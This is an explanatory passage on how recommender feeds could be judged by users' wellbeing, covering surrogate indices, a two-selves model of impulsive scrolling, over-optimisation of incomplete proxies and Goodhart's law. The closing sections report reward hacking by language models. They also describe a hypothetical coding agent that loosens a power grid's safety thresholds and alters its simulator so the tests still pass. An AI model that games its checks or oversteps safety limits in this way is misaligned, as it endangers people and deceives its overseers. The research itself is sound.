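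Two remedies help somewhat. The company can ask people the same question before the test starts, as Allcott and colleagues did. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, this cuts the number of people needed by about half. The company can also test many changes together by keeping a group of users on the old feed for a year. If fifty changes each add 0.001 SD and their effects add up, the total is 0.05 SD, and 6,400 answers in each group would be enough. The company would know that the changes had helped overall, but not which ones were responsible. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms usually reserve such long comparisons for their most important changes, because they take a lot of engineering work to maintain.

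### Why a life-satisfaction score can't rank posts

It is easier to use wellbeing surveys to judge a change to the whole feed than to train a ranking model. Training requires a huge number of examples that connect a particular post to a particular result, and the surveys don't provide them.

All users produce clicks, but few answer surveys, and those who do differ from those who don't. For the 2025 study, Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users. Of these, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 43,249 agreed to deactivate and enrolled, and 19,857 ended up in the main sample, fewer than one in 500 of those invited. This sample was more liberal and more active in civic life than Facebook's users as a whole. Researchers can give under-represented groups extra weight, but they can't correct for differences they haven't measured, such as whether people were already fed up with Facebook.

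The answers also come too late to show which post mattered. A user who sees 100 posts a day would have seen 3,500 over the five extra weeks of the experiment. If each contributed equally to the 0.06 SD, one post accounts for about 0.000017 SD, and by the formula above, testing that post would need 54 billion people in each group.

Some posts matter more than others, and a model can learn from millions of similar posts. It might find that people who watch a lot of videos about insomnia are less satisfied with their lives, but they may be watching because they can't sleep. Allcott and colleagues checked how much this kind of problem matters by estimating the effect of Facebook and Instagram from non-experimental data on the same people. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes suggested that leaving the platforms made people feel worse. A model trained to predict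 life satisfaction from viewing histories would learn from non-experimental data too.

Surveys that ask about one post at a time, such as Meta's "worth your time" surveys on Facebook, avoid the problem of attribution. Stray and colleagues think predicting the answers is a promising method, provided that someone keeps checking the predictions against real answers. But these surveys measure a person's opinion of a post shortly after seeing it, which may have little to do with how their life is going six months later.

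### Fast signals for slow outcomes

Companies have a similar problem with their business goals. They want to know whether a change will keep users active in six months, and they have a week of data. Many use a surrogate, a fast signal that they choose because it predicts the slow outcome. A surrogate index combines several such signals. For wellbeing, it might work like this:

1. The company collects past data on fast signals, such as "worth your time" answers and messages to friends, and on the same users' life satisfaction six months later.
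2. It trains a model to predict life satisfaction from the fast signals.
3. In a new one-week A/B test, it uses the model to predict each user's future life satisfaction.
4. It compares the average prediction in the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two conditions under which this gives the right answer, assuming that the company assigned users to the new test at random. The first, surrogacy, is that once we know a user's fast signals and her characteristics before the test, knowing her group does not help us predict the outcome any better. In symbols, A ⊥ Y | S, X, where A is the group, Y the outcome, S the fast signals and X the earlier characteristics. The second, comparability, is that the signals predict the outcome in the same way in the new test as in the past data.

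Surrogacy fails if a change affects people in a way that the fast signals don't record. A feed that keeps users awake might make them less satisfied with life while their messages and survey answers stay the same. Surrogacy also fails if something else causes both the signal and the outcome. Suppose each extra daily message in past data goes with 0.02 SD more life satisfaction, but only because sociable people send more messages and are happier anyway. If the company adds a one-tap birthday greeting button and users send five more messages a day, the index predicts a gain of 0.1 SD, more than people got from leaving Facebook. The real effect could be zero, or negative if the greetings are annoying.

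A company that optimises the index makes such mistakes more likely, because it looks for the easiest ways to raise the fast signals. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from the workshop. A team finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it starts sending a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day activity without giving anybody a reason to stay. At worst, the surrogate rises while the outcome falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this "surrogate paradox" could increase engagement in the short term and reduce retention in the long term.

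Surrogates have nonetheless worked fairly well for business metrics. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that, of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% were ones it would also have launched based on two months of data. The index identified 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on those data. But Netflix was using early values of a metric to predict later values of the same metric, which is easier than predicting life satisfaction from clicks and messages.

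The experts at the workshop mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. Changes to content quality are one exception, and they are the kind of change a team concerned with wellbeing would want to test. Facebook once removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When the search engine Bing deliberately gave some users worse results, they searched harder at first and then gradually came back less often.

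A company can find such errors only by running long experiments that measure the slow outcome itself. To learn an index from experiments alone, it needs at least as many experiments as the index has signals, and Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few even for business metrics. For wellbeing, each experiment would also need thousands of completed questionnaires, or hundreds of thousands if the effects are modest. Without such experiments, an index can look more trustworthy than it is. Its margins of error are narrow because its predictions vary less than people's real answers, and they don't account for the risk that the index measures the wrong thing.

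### Asking again after a chatbot conversation

Stray and colleagues called long-term wellbeing a major open problem for recommender systems, and four years later a group at Google reached much the same conclusion. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) write that companies moved from optimising clicks to optimising "long-term value", but mostly took that to mean retention, and that measuring and optimising wellbeing itself "remains an open challenge". They expect chatbots to have the same problem, because developers train them largely on which answer people prefer at the time. Studies that follow people for months are hard to scale, and their results usually arrive after the developers have finished the model.

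*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbot companies offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term wellbeing. It describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for several weeks may keep the user from facing the truth. Nobody rating a single answer would notice this.

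Anderson and colleagues want companies to ask willing users follow-up questions days or weeks later, such as whether they regret a conversation or have made progress towards a goal. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots, and would train on them only if the questions proved valid. For evaluating whole studies, they suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler. For training, their cheapest option is to score each response for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. A more expensive option is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Both are surrogates, and could fail in the same ways as the birthday greetings. The most expensive option compares whole conversations by how people later feel about them.

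Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers will be few, biased and sensitive, but reply that companies already optimise engagement and retention without checking how this affects people's lives. That is a good reason to collect the answers, though it doesn't reduce the number needed. Chatbots have one advantage over feeds. A conversation about whether to leave a job concerns a single decision, which the company can ask about a month later. By then, hardly anyone would remember most of the posts in a feed.

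## Does what people watch and click show what makes them happy?

Platforms learn about their users mostly by recording what they do, because survey answers are scarce and clicks are easy to collect. This works well for some questions. If Ana finishes every comedy clip and abandons every cooking video, she almost certainly prefers comedy to cooking. But her clicks are much weaker evidence of whether an hour on the app was good for her.

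This method assumes that a person who picks A when she could have had B prefers A. Economists call this revealed preference, as opposed to stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Revealed preference is much more practical for a feed because predicted clicks can give any post a score for any user, even when there are far too many posts to read. On Twitter, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million daily users wrote some 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred.

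### A platform that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that feeds would still leave people dissatisfied if platforms cared only about their users and not about advertising. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The host has nothing to gain from refilling it, but he has mistaken behaviour for preference. He would probably have been right to draw the same conclusion if the guest had been eating salad.

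Their model gives each user two selves. One acts on impulse, while the other thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, as long as she still wants more.
- W is her outside option, the value of whatever else she could do in the time it takes to view one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants another.
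- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries her on to the next one before the considered self can step in.

A visit has two parts. In the first, the considered self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves her better off by v − W. In the second, she has had enough but impulse keeps her scrolling, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

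items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that for Ana v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. She wants five items on average, gains a point from each of them, and loses a point for every item after that.

| Chance p that impulse keeps Ana scrolling | Items per visit | Net welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | +1 |
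| 0.833 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

In the last row, Ana is far-sighted enough to know that opening the app would leave her 4 points worse off, so she stays away and the platform records no items. An engineer who made the feed steadily more tempting would see her visits grow from five items to ten and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that, if only p varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user's welfare falls to zero. They think this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

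Ana's escape depends on her knowing what a visit is worth. If she believes that p is 0.8 when it is 0.9, she keeps coming back because she expects to gain a point, but she loses four. She may also end up in the feed without deciding to open it, for instance because a friend sent her a video.

### When engagement and welfare rise together

A longer visit can also mean that Ana is better off. Suppose the platform finds better posts, so that v rises from 2 to 2.1 and q from 0.8 to 0.9, with no impulsive scrolling. Ana now views ten items and gains 11 points. She also viewed ten items when p was five-sixths, but gained nothing. The platform can't tell these two feeds apart by the length of her visits.

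Tempting posts may also be better posts. If v = 2 + p, so that value rises with temptation, making the feed more tempting helps Ana at first. When p reaches 0.55, her visits have grown from 5 items to 6.2 and her welfare from 5 points to 6.5. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising while her welfare falls. Engagement peaks at 14.5 items, where her welfare is again zero.

Engagement can be a poor guide to happiness even when people don't watch on impulse. Suppose Ana wants to fix a tap. One set of videos has v = 3 and q = 0.5, so she watches two and gains 4 points. A padded series has v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, so she watches ten and gains 2. She chose every video deliberately, but a platform that maximises viewing would still give her the padded series. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best one, it either tempts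 the user more or, like the padded series, holds their interest longer while giving them less per item.

They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies between 1.95 and 2.05, and the best possible feed would keep Ana for five items, then she loses at most about 0.6 of her 5 points with the most engaging feed. A collection of lectures might come close to these conditions, but a feed that mixes lectures with gossip and quarrels probably doesn't.

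A platform would need far fewer survey answers to find out which situation it is in than to rank posts. If users say they wanted five items and the logs record nine, the four unwanted items imply that p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this regretted use the new cost function, because it would be zero for a user who never opens the app.

The number of people who return also gives some evidence of users' welfare. Suppose Ben has less to do in the evenings than Ana, so his W is 0.5. At p = 0.8, they each visit and view 9 items. At p = 0.9, Ana quits, while Ben stays and views 14. The average visit among active users has risen from 9 items to 14, but the average across both people has fallen from 9 to 7. The company could therefore detect Ana's loss by counting the people who return, but it would miss the drop in Ben's welfare from 5.5 points to 3.

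The platform can also insert breaks and see who leaves. In the model, a break is an item that has no value and neither tempts nor satisfies the user. If one item in five is a break, Ana's welfare from the feed with p = 0.9 rises from −4 points per visit to 1.2, and she starts using it again. In the feed without temptation, the same breaks lower her welfare from 5 points to 3.75. Longer menus also have mixed effects. Showing more thumbnails gives her considered self better options, but it also raises the chance that one of them triggers an impulse. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten does is 65%.

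### What people say about the posts they get

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one.

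Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 SD higher, even though the algorithm made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own experiments. For political tweets, they rated its choices 0.18 SD lower. The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger (0.75 SD) and made readers angrier (0.37 SD). Across all topics, the algorithm's choices made people feel more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness, so a company that measured only happiness would have concluded that the algorithm made people feel better.

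Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, and made readers happier. But this ranking reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side, so people saw fewer attacks on their own side and about as many on their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, most of this problem went away. Because the exercise used so few tweets, many of them picked by the engagement algorithm, it can't show what a whole feed built on stated preferences would look like.

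Following an account is also behaviour, and usually more deliberate than pausing over a tweet, so this audit did not simply compare what people do with what they say. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, show how much the type of behaviour matters. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and had a language model identify the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

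| Behaviour | Correlation with stated values, Democrats | Correlation with stated values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost what they agree with, but they often reply to posts they object to. X's formula gave replies much more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with posts that offend them and the algorithm then shows them more of these posts. They haven't tested this directly, and replies made up only 6.8% of the actions they recorded. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. X has since replaced its ranking system.

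Neither study measured happiness. A person who values kindness may still enjoy a good argument.

### How much use do people regret?

Economists can test for impulsive use without relying only on what people say. They offer people a way to restrict their own use in advance, such as a phone lock, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to want.

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app on their phones. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group couldn't override them immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end of the study.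 The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, which reduced it by 56 minutes a day. Using the apps less evidently weakened the habit, since these people still used them 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

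From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the measured 22-minute effect, this estimate depends on an economic model of how habits build up. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and they expect that offering the feature without this help would have had a smaller effect. Participants predicted their future use fairly well, underestimating it by only about 4%. That supports the far-sighted Ana of the two-selves model, at least when researchers remind people of their recent screen time before asking for a prediction.

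Self-control problems don't imply that people would be better off without these apps. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, estimate that these problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the total value that Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. In Ana's example, if 31% of the items she views are unwanted, p is about 0.69 and a visit still leaves her 2.75 points better off.

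The gains in wellbeing were modest too. The paid reduction raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The time limits raised the index by 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. So people can want to cut back on something, and pay to do it, without becoming noticeably happier when they succeed.

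### Using an app one wishes did not exist

Careful choices can mislead as well. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied students who keep using TikTok and Instagram because everyone else does. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for over 1,000 American college students. On average, TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55, but this fell to $39 when fewer other students on campus were using it. The researchers then asked what payment users would want if TikTok were switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included. On average, users would instead have paid $24 to have it switched off.

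Both answers make sense if being the only person without TikTok is worse than nobody having it. Students most often gave the fear of missing out as their reason for using a product they wished everyone would lose. Some also mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

In the two-selves model, this is a problem with W, the value of time offline. Suppose the feed is so tempting (p = 0.9) that Ana has quit, and then all her friends move their conversations into the app. Her evenings offline become lonelier, and W falls from 1 to 0.5. A visit gives her 10 points from 14 items, while the same time offline now gives her only 7, so she comes back. Before her friends moved, that time offline was worth 14. The platform would see that it had won her back, and her return is a reasonable decision that reveals a real preference, but she is worse off than she was before her friends moved.

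A company can therefore gain users by making life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues point in particular to features that widen the gap between people with and without accounts. A/B tests usually won't detect this harm, because people in both test groups share the same social circles.

Students disagreed more than the averages show, and some would presumably lose a product they love. College students on one campus depend on each other's company more than most adults do. The experiment is better evidence that such traps exist than of how common they are among users worldwide.

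### What choices are good for

Choice data can answer questions that no survey could. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, most of whom worked at Netflix, modelled what two million American users chose from about 7,000 films and shows. They estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler:

| Replacement | Fall in viewing |
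|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | 4% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | 12% |
| Random titles | 16% |

They also asked why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51% of the difference is because these people were already more inclined to watch it. Another 42% is because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix chooses to show it to. Only 7% comes from the effect that showing the title would have on anybody. That last share would be far larger if viewers watched whatever was in front of them. The researchers checked their model with an experiment that randomly changed how prominent different categories were. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what happened.

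Netflix's recommender is clearly good at finding things that people will choose to watch. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to put a precise value on this for users. The two-selves model shows why that is wise, since viewing would rise by the same amount whether the recommender found better films or just films that are harder to turn off.

A recommendation's value to a user depends on what she would otherwise have done. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies this comparison to outings, where a bad suggestion also wastes the journey. The regret of following a recommendation is the net benefit of the best available option minus that of the recommended one. Suppose Ana would gain 8 points of enjoyment from a famous restaurant across town but lose 3 to travel, while she would gain 6 from a café on her street and lose half a point. The restaurant would leave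 her 5 points better off than staying at home, but her regret would be half a point because the café would leave her 5.5 points better off. The proposed system makes a suggestion only if its expected regret is below a set limit.

In a simulated city with 250 residents, an ordinary recommender left 43.8% of them better off than they would have been without it and 39.7% worse off. With the regret limit, 51.8% were better off and 31.3% worse off, partly because the system withheld a suggestion 45% of the time instead of 33%. The residents' enjoyment followed a formula, so the result shows only that the method works when welfare resembles that formula. In a real city or a real feed, the company would have to estimate how Ana's evening would have gone without its advice, and her clicks contain little information about that.

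### Who gets to overrule a choice?

Stated preferences also have a weakness, because people don't have to act on what they say. Ana can tell the app out of ambition that she wants more Portuguese lessons and then skip every one. This is partly why economists have long preferred to study what people choose rather than what they say, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers have tried to combine the two. The 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues describes a method that counts passive engagement only as far as it agrees with and helps predict what users say they want. It also describes a "System 2 recommender" by Agarwal and colleagues, which uses the timing of people's return visits to infer what they value on reflection. This avoids asking people anything, but a student who returns because she fears missing out would look like a satisfied one. (Both methods also take people's wishes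 as given, although recommendations may change them.)

Ranking posts by Ana's considered wishes also raises a moral objection, because it treats the self who makes plans as the real Ana. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly count only the long-run self's preferences as her actual ones. But the tired woman on the sofa is Ana too, and her plans may be too strict. She might resolve to study every evening and later be glad she skipped some. A company that ignored her taps whenever it judged them impulsive would be treating an adult like a child, and it would have a commercial interest in which taps it judged impulsive.

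This objection is strong against a company that secretly corrects its users. It is a weaker defence of ranking by engagement, because Ana's choices conflict. She taps on a quarrel tonight, but last month she chose whom to follow, and yesterday she may have set a time limit. A system that gives the tap the most weight also overrules some of her choices.

The phone experiment suggests respecting both selves by letting people limit their own use if they want to. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and for 22%, self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day. A strict limit for everyone would burden these people for little benefit. Voluntary limits help those who want them, but few people use the tools that most platforms and phones already have, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Allcott and colleagues suggest regular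 prompts, or default limits that users can change or turn off.

A limit also doesn't have to be absolute. Some participants could extend theirs immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. The idea behind the delay is that temptation fades quickly. If Ana still wants another half hour after a two-minute wait, that is better evidence of what she wants than her first tap was.

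Allcott and colleagues apply similar reasoning to app design. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance to remove it, and merely engaging if they would keep it. Autoplay might be addictive for Ana and engaging for Ben. A company could find out by asking each of them the day before whether they want autoplay, and then follow their answers.

None of this helps a student who uses TikTok because her friends do. A time limit would only leave her out, so she needs her friends to stop too. Some American parents have coordinated in this way through Wait Until 8th, a pledge not to give children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. Over 145,000 families have joined. Students could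 make a similar pact about an app. It would bind only those who sign, whereas a campus-wide ban would also take TikTok away from students who are glad to have it.

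## Why can't the right cost function be fixed in advance?

Some people expect a feed to go wrong if the company fixes its cost function in advance and never revises it, and they give four separate reasons. Any list of what matters leaves something out. A system that optimises hard will sacrifice whatever the list omits. A feed changes its users, including what they want. And people disagree about what is good and keep learning about it.

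A fixed objective becomes riskier the harder a system optimises it, though none of this proves that every fixed objective fails. Revising the objective helps only if somebody can see what it leaves out.

### Things nobody wrote down

Economists know this problem from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract between someone who wants a job done and the person who does it. A complete contract would cover every possible situation, and almost nobody can write one. In the paper's example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas and that neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop.

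Objectives have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee everything. An engineer who chose a weight for replies before chatbots could write them didn't plan for automated flattery. Some things take too much work to specify, and others are impossible to check. A feed can't rank posts by an effect on wellbeing that nobody can measure, just as a contract can't depend on a fact that no court can verify.

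People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. This may be the best argument for revising a feed's objective. It holds even if a complete objective is possible, as long as learning from experience is easier than guessing everything beforehand.

The comparison is imperfect because courts and custom help fill gaps in a contract, while ranking software has only its formula. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled collecting points without finishing the race. On the other hand, a worker has her own interests, while a ranking system has only the objective its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that any difference between that objective and what the designers want creates a similar conflict.

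But a gap doesn't always do harm, and most pea deliveries go well. A formula with no term for accuracy might still favour accurate posts if people happen to like them. To show that the things a formula omits will get worse, one needs a reason why raising its score would reduce them.

### Trading away what doesn't count

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives that reason in a mathematical model. The model represents the state of the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designers give the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as it can.

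Their example is a feed with four attributes:

- A is advertising revenue, which depends on watch time or clicks.
- B is the quality of engagement, such as meaningful interactions.
- C is the diversity of the content.
- D is the wellbeing of the community.

The designers care about the sum of all four:

utility = A + B + C + D

Users' attention and the space on their screens are limited, which the model expresses as

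A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B. Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and wellbeing, and the system raises A and B in equal steps.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
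| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses only 3 of the 100 units of attention, because 2² − 1² = 3. Raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). After that the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, which is over-optimisation. A manager who saw only A + B would think the feed had improved at every step.

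Picking a different pair of attributes doesn't solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair, and each time utility ended up below its starting value.

Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Name any level of utility, however low. If the conditions hold, a system that pushes an incomplete proxy as far as possible will eventually bring utility down to that level or lower, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever optimisation method the system uses. There are two main conditions:

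- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough.

The first condition typically holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses. The second fails in the feed example, where the loss stops at 14.1. Pushing diversity below zero wouldn't free any attention, because the square of a negative number is positive. On a real feed, diversity has a minimum, since posts can't be more alike than identical. It is less clear how far a community's wellbeing could fall, and we can't work that out from the theorem.

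### Changing the proxy along the way

One remedy is to forbid the system to affect anything outside the proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the example this rule leaves no room for improvement, because holding C and D at 7 limits A² + B² to 2, and A + B is already at its maximum under that limit. The designers would also have to protect attributes they had never thought of.

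Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. To choose the attributes for the next interval, they use a quantity called sensitivity:

sensitivity = utility gained from slightly more of an attribute ÷ resources it uses

In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and community wellbeing, so revenue plus engagement quality (A + B) is the right proxy at first. According to Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy also raises utility, as long as the system stays close to its starting point.

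Optimisation must therefore be slow enough for the people in charge to review and correct the system before it moves too far. If A and B rise by one point between reviews, the team reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), finds that all four sensitivities are 0.1, and has to stop the system there. If they rise by six points, the feed jumps from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7, 7, 1, 1). Utility is 16 at both reviews, so the team never learns that it reached 20 in between. Stopping on time also means that the company gives up a further 41% gain in the proxy.

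In the model, a team that reviews slightly too late can still repair the mistake. At (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), diversity and community wellbeing have become the more sensitive attributes, so making C + D the new proxy moves the feed back towards the best state. On a real platform, though, the people who made the community pleasant may have left by then.

Theorem 3 also requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it lowers diversity only to gain revenue or engagement quality. Without that assumption, the system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best plan for this worst case is to switch the system off at once and gain nothing. Real feeds can come close to this case, since a formula that doesn't count accuracy will put a false post above a true one for a 0.1% higher chance of a like.

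Combining the two remedies works best. At each step, the system trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, it could trade revenue against diversity until both are at 5, then engagement quality against community wellbeing, and arrive at (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads to the best possible state, although it needs the assumptions of both remedies.

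### Somebody has to see what is missing

In the model, the human sees all four attributes at every review. But the designers left community wellbeing out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it. If they can measure it well enough for a review, why not put it in the objective from the start?

Wellbeing surveys can't rank posts, but they can provide the one figure a review needs for the whole feed. However, surveys miss small effects unless their samples are huge, so a review based on them could detect a severe drop in wellbeing but overlook a slow decline.

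Rough measurements would be good enough in the example. Suppose the team overestimates diversity and community wellbeing by one point each. It will stop at about (5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5), where utility is 19.9. If it overestimates them by four points, it will stop where utility is 18.3, still well above the starting value of 16. Revision still works despite these errors because utility changes slowly near its peak. But if the survey shows a 7 no matter how far wellbeing falls, the team will carry on to (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is back at its starting value.

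The model also assumes that the human knows how much each attribute matters. A real team could weigh them wrongly or miss a fifth attribute.

### When the top scores are mistakes

Over-optimisation can happen even when the objective covers everything, if the measurements contain errors. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when it holds. They write

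measure = goal + error

Items reach the top of a ranking because they are good or because errors make their scores too high. The number of items ranked there by mistake depends mainly on how common very large errors are.

If the measure's errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), very large errors are extremely rare and choosing the highest scores is nearly harmless. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, the measure remains informative down to roughly the best one in 50 billion. Under a power law, huge errors are much more common, and with the same correlation, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can be counterproductive. X's feed shows roughly 1% of its candidates, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

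The power-law figures come from a simple case in which the goal has a maximum and the errors are independent of the goal. In that case, extreme selection at worst chooses items that are no better than random ones. If the errors are largest for the worst items, as they might be when malicious rumours attract huge numbers of replies, the harm has no limit. But if a few posts are enormously valuable and the errors are modest, choosing the posts with the top scores works very well. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this "benign Goodhart".

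To find out which case applies to its feed, a company has to study the highest-ranked posts, because a high average correlation between predicted and actual survey answers isn't enough. Which case applies can also change during optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how, early in the training of language models, higher proxy scores go with better responses, but later the models learn to produce responses that look good to evaluators without being better.

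### Does a more capable system need a better objective?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that judge a system only by outcomes, not by its actions. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of power cuts and on passing simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid in greater danger than a less competent agent could have caused.

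They also calculate how much information about the designers' wishes a safe objective must contain. Simplified, the result is

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × bits needed to pick out a safe outcome

Attainability is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome. If that chance is one in a million, the designers need about a million alternatives in case their first choices are impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and specifying a million times that much would be infeasible.

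The minimum depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the designers require an average value of 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, and optimising a random objective would give about 0.01. With an attainability of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photo and far less than platforms collect every day. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of others. In practice it often does, which is why feeds work. For example, a user who hides one insult probably wants to see fewer insults in general.

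The result is therefore more worrying for powerful agents than for today's feeds, which mostly rank posts that people have already written. A ranking formula can't rewrite its users' survey answers the way the coding agent altered its simulator.

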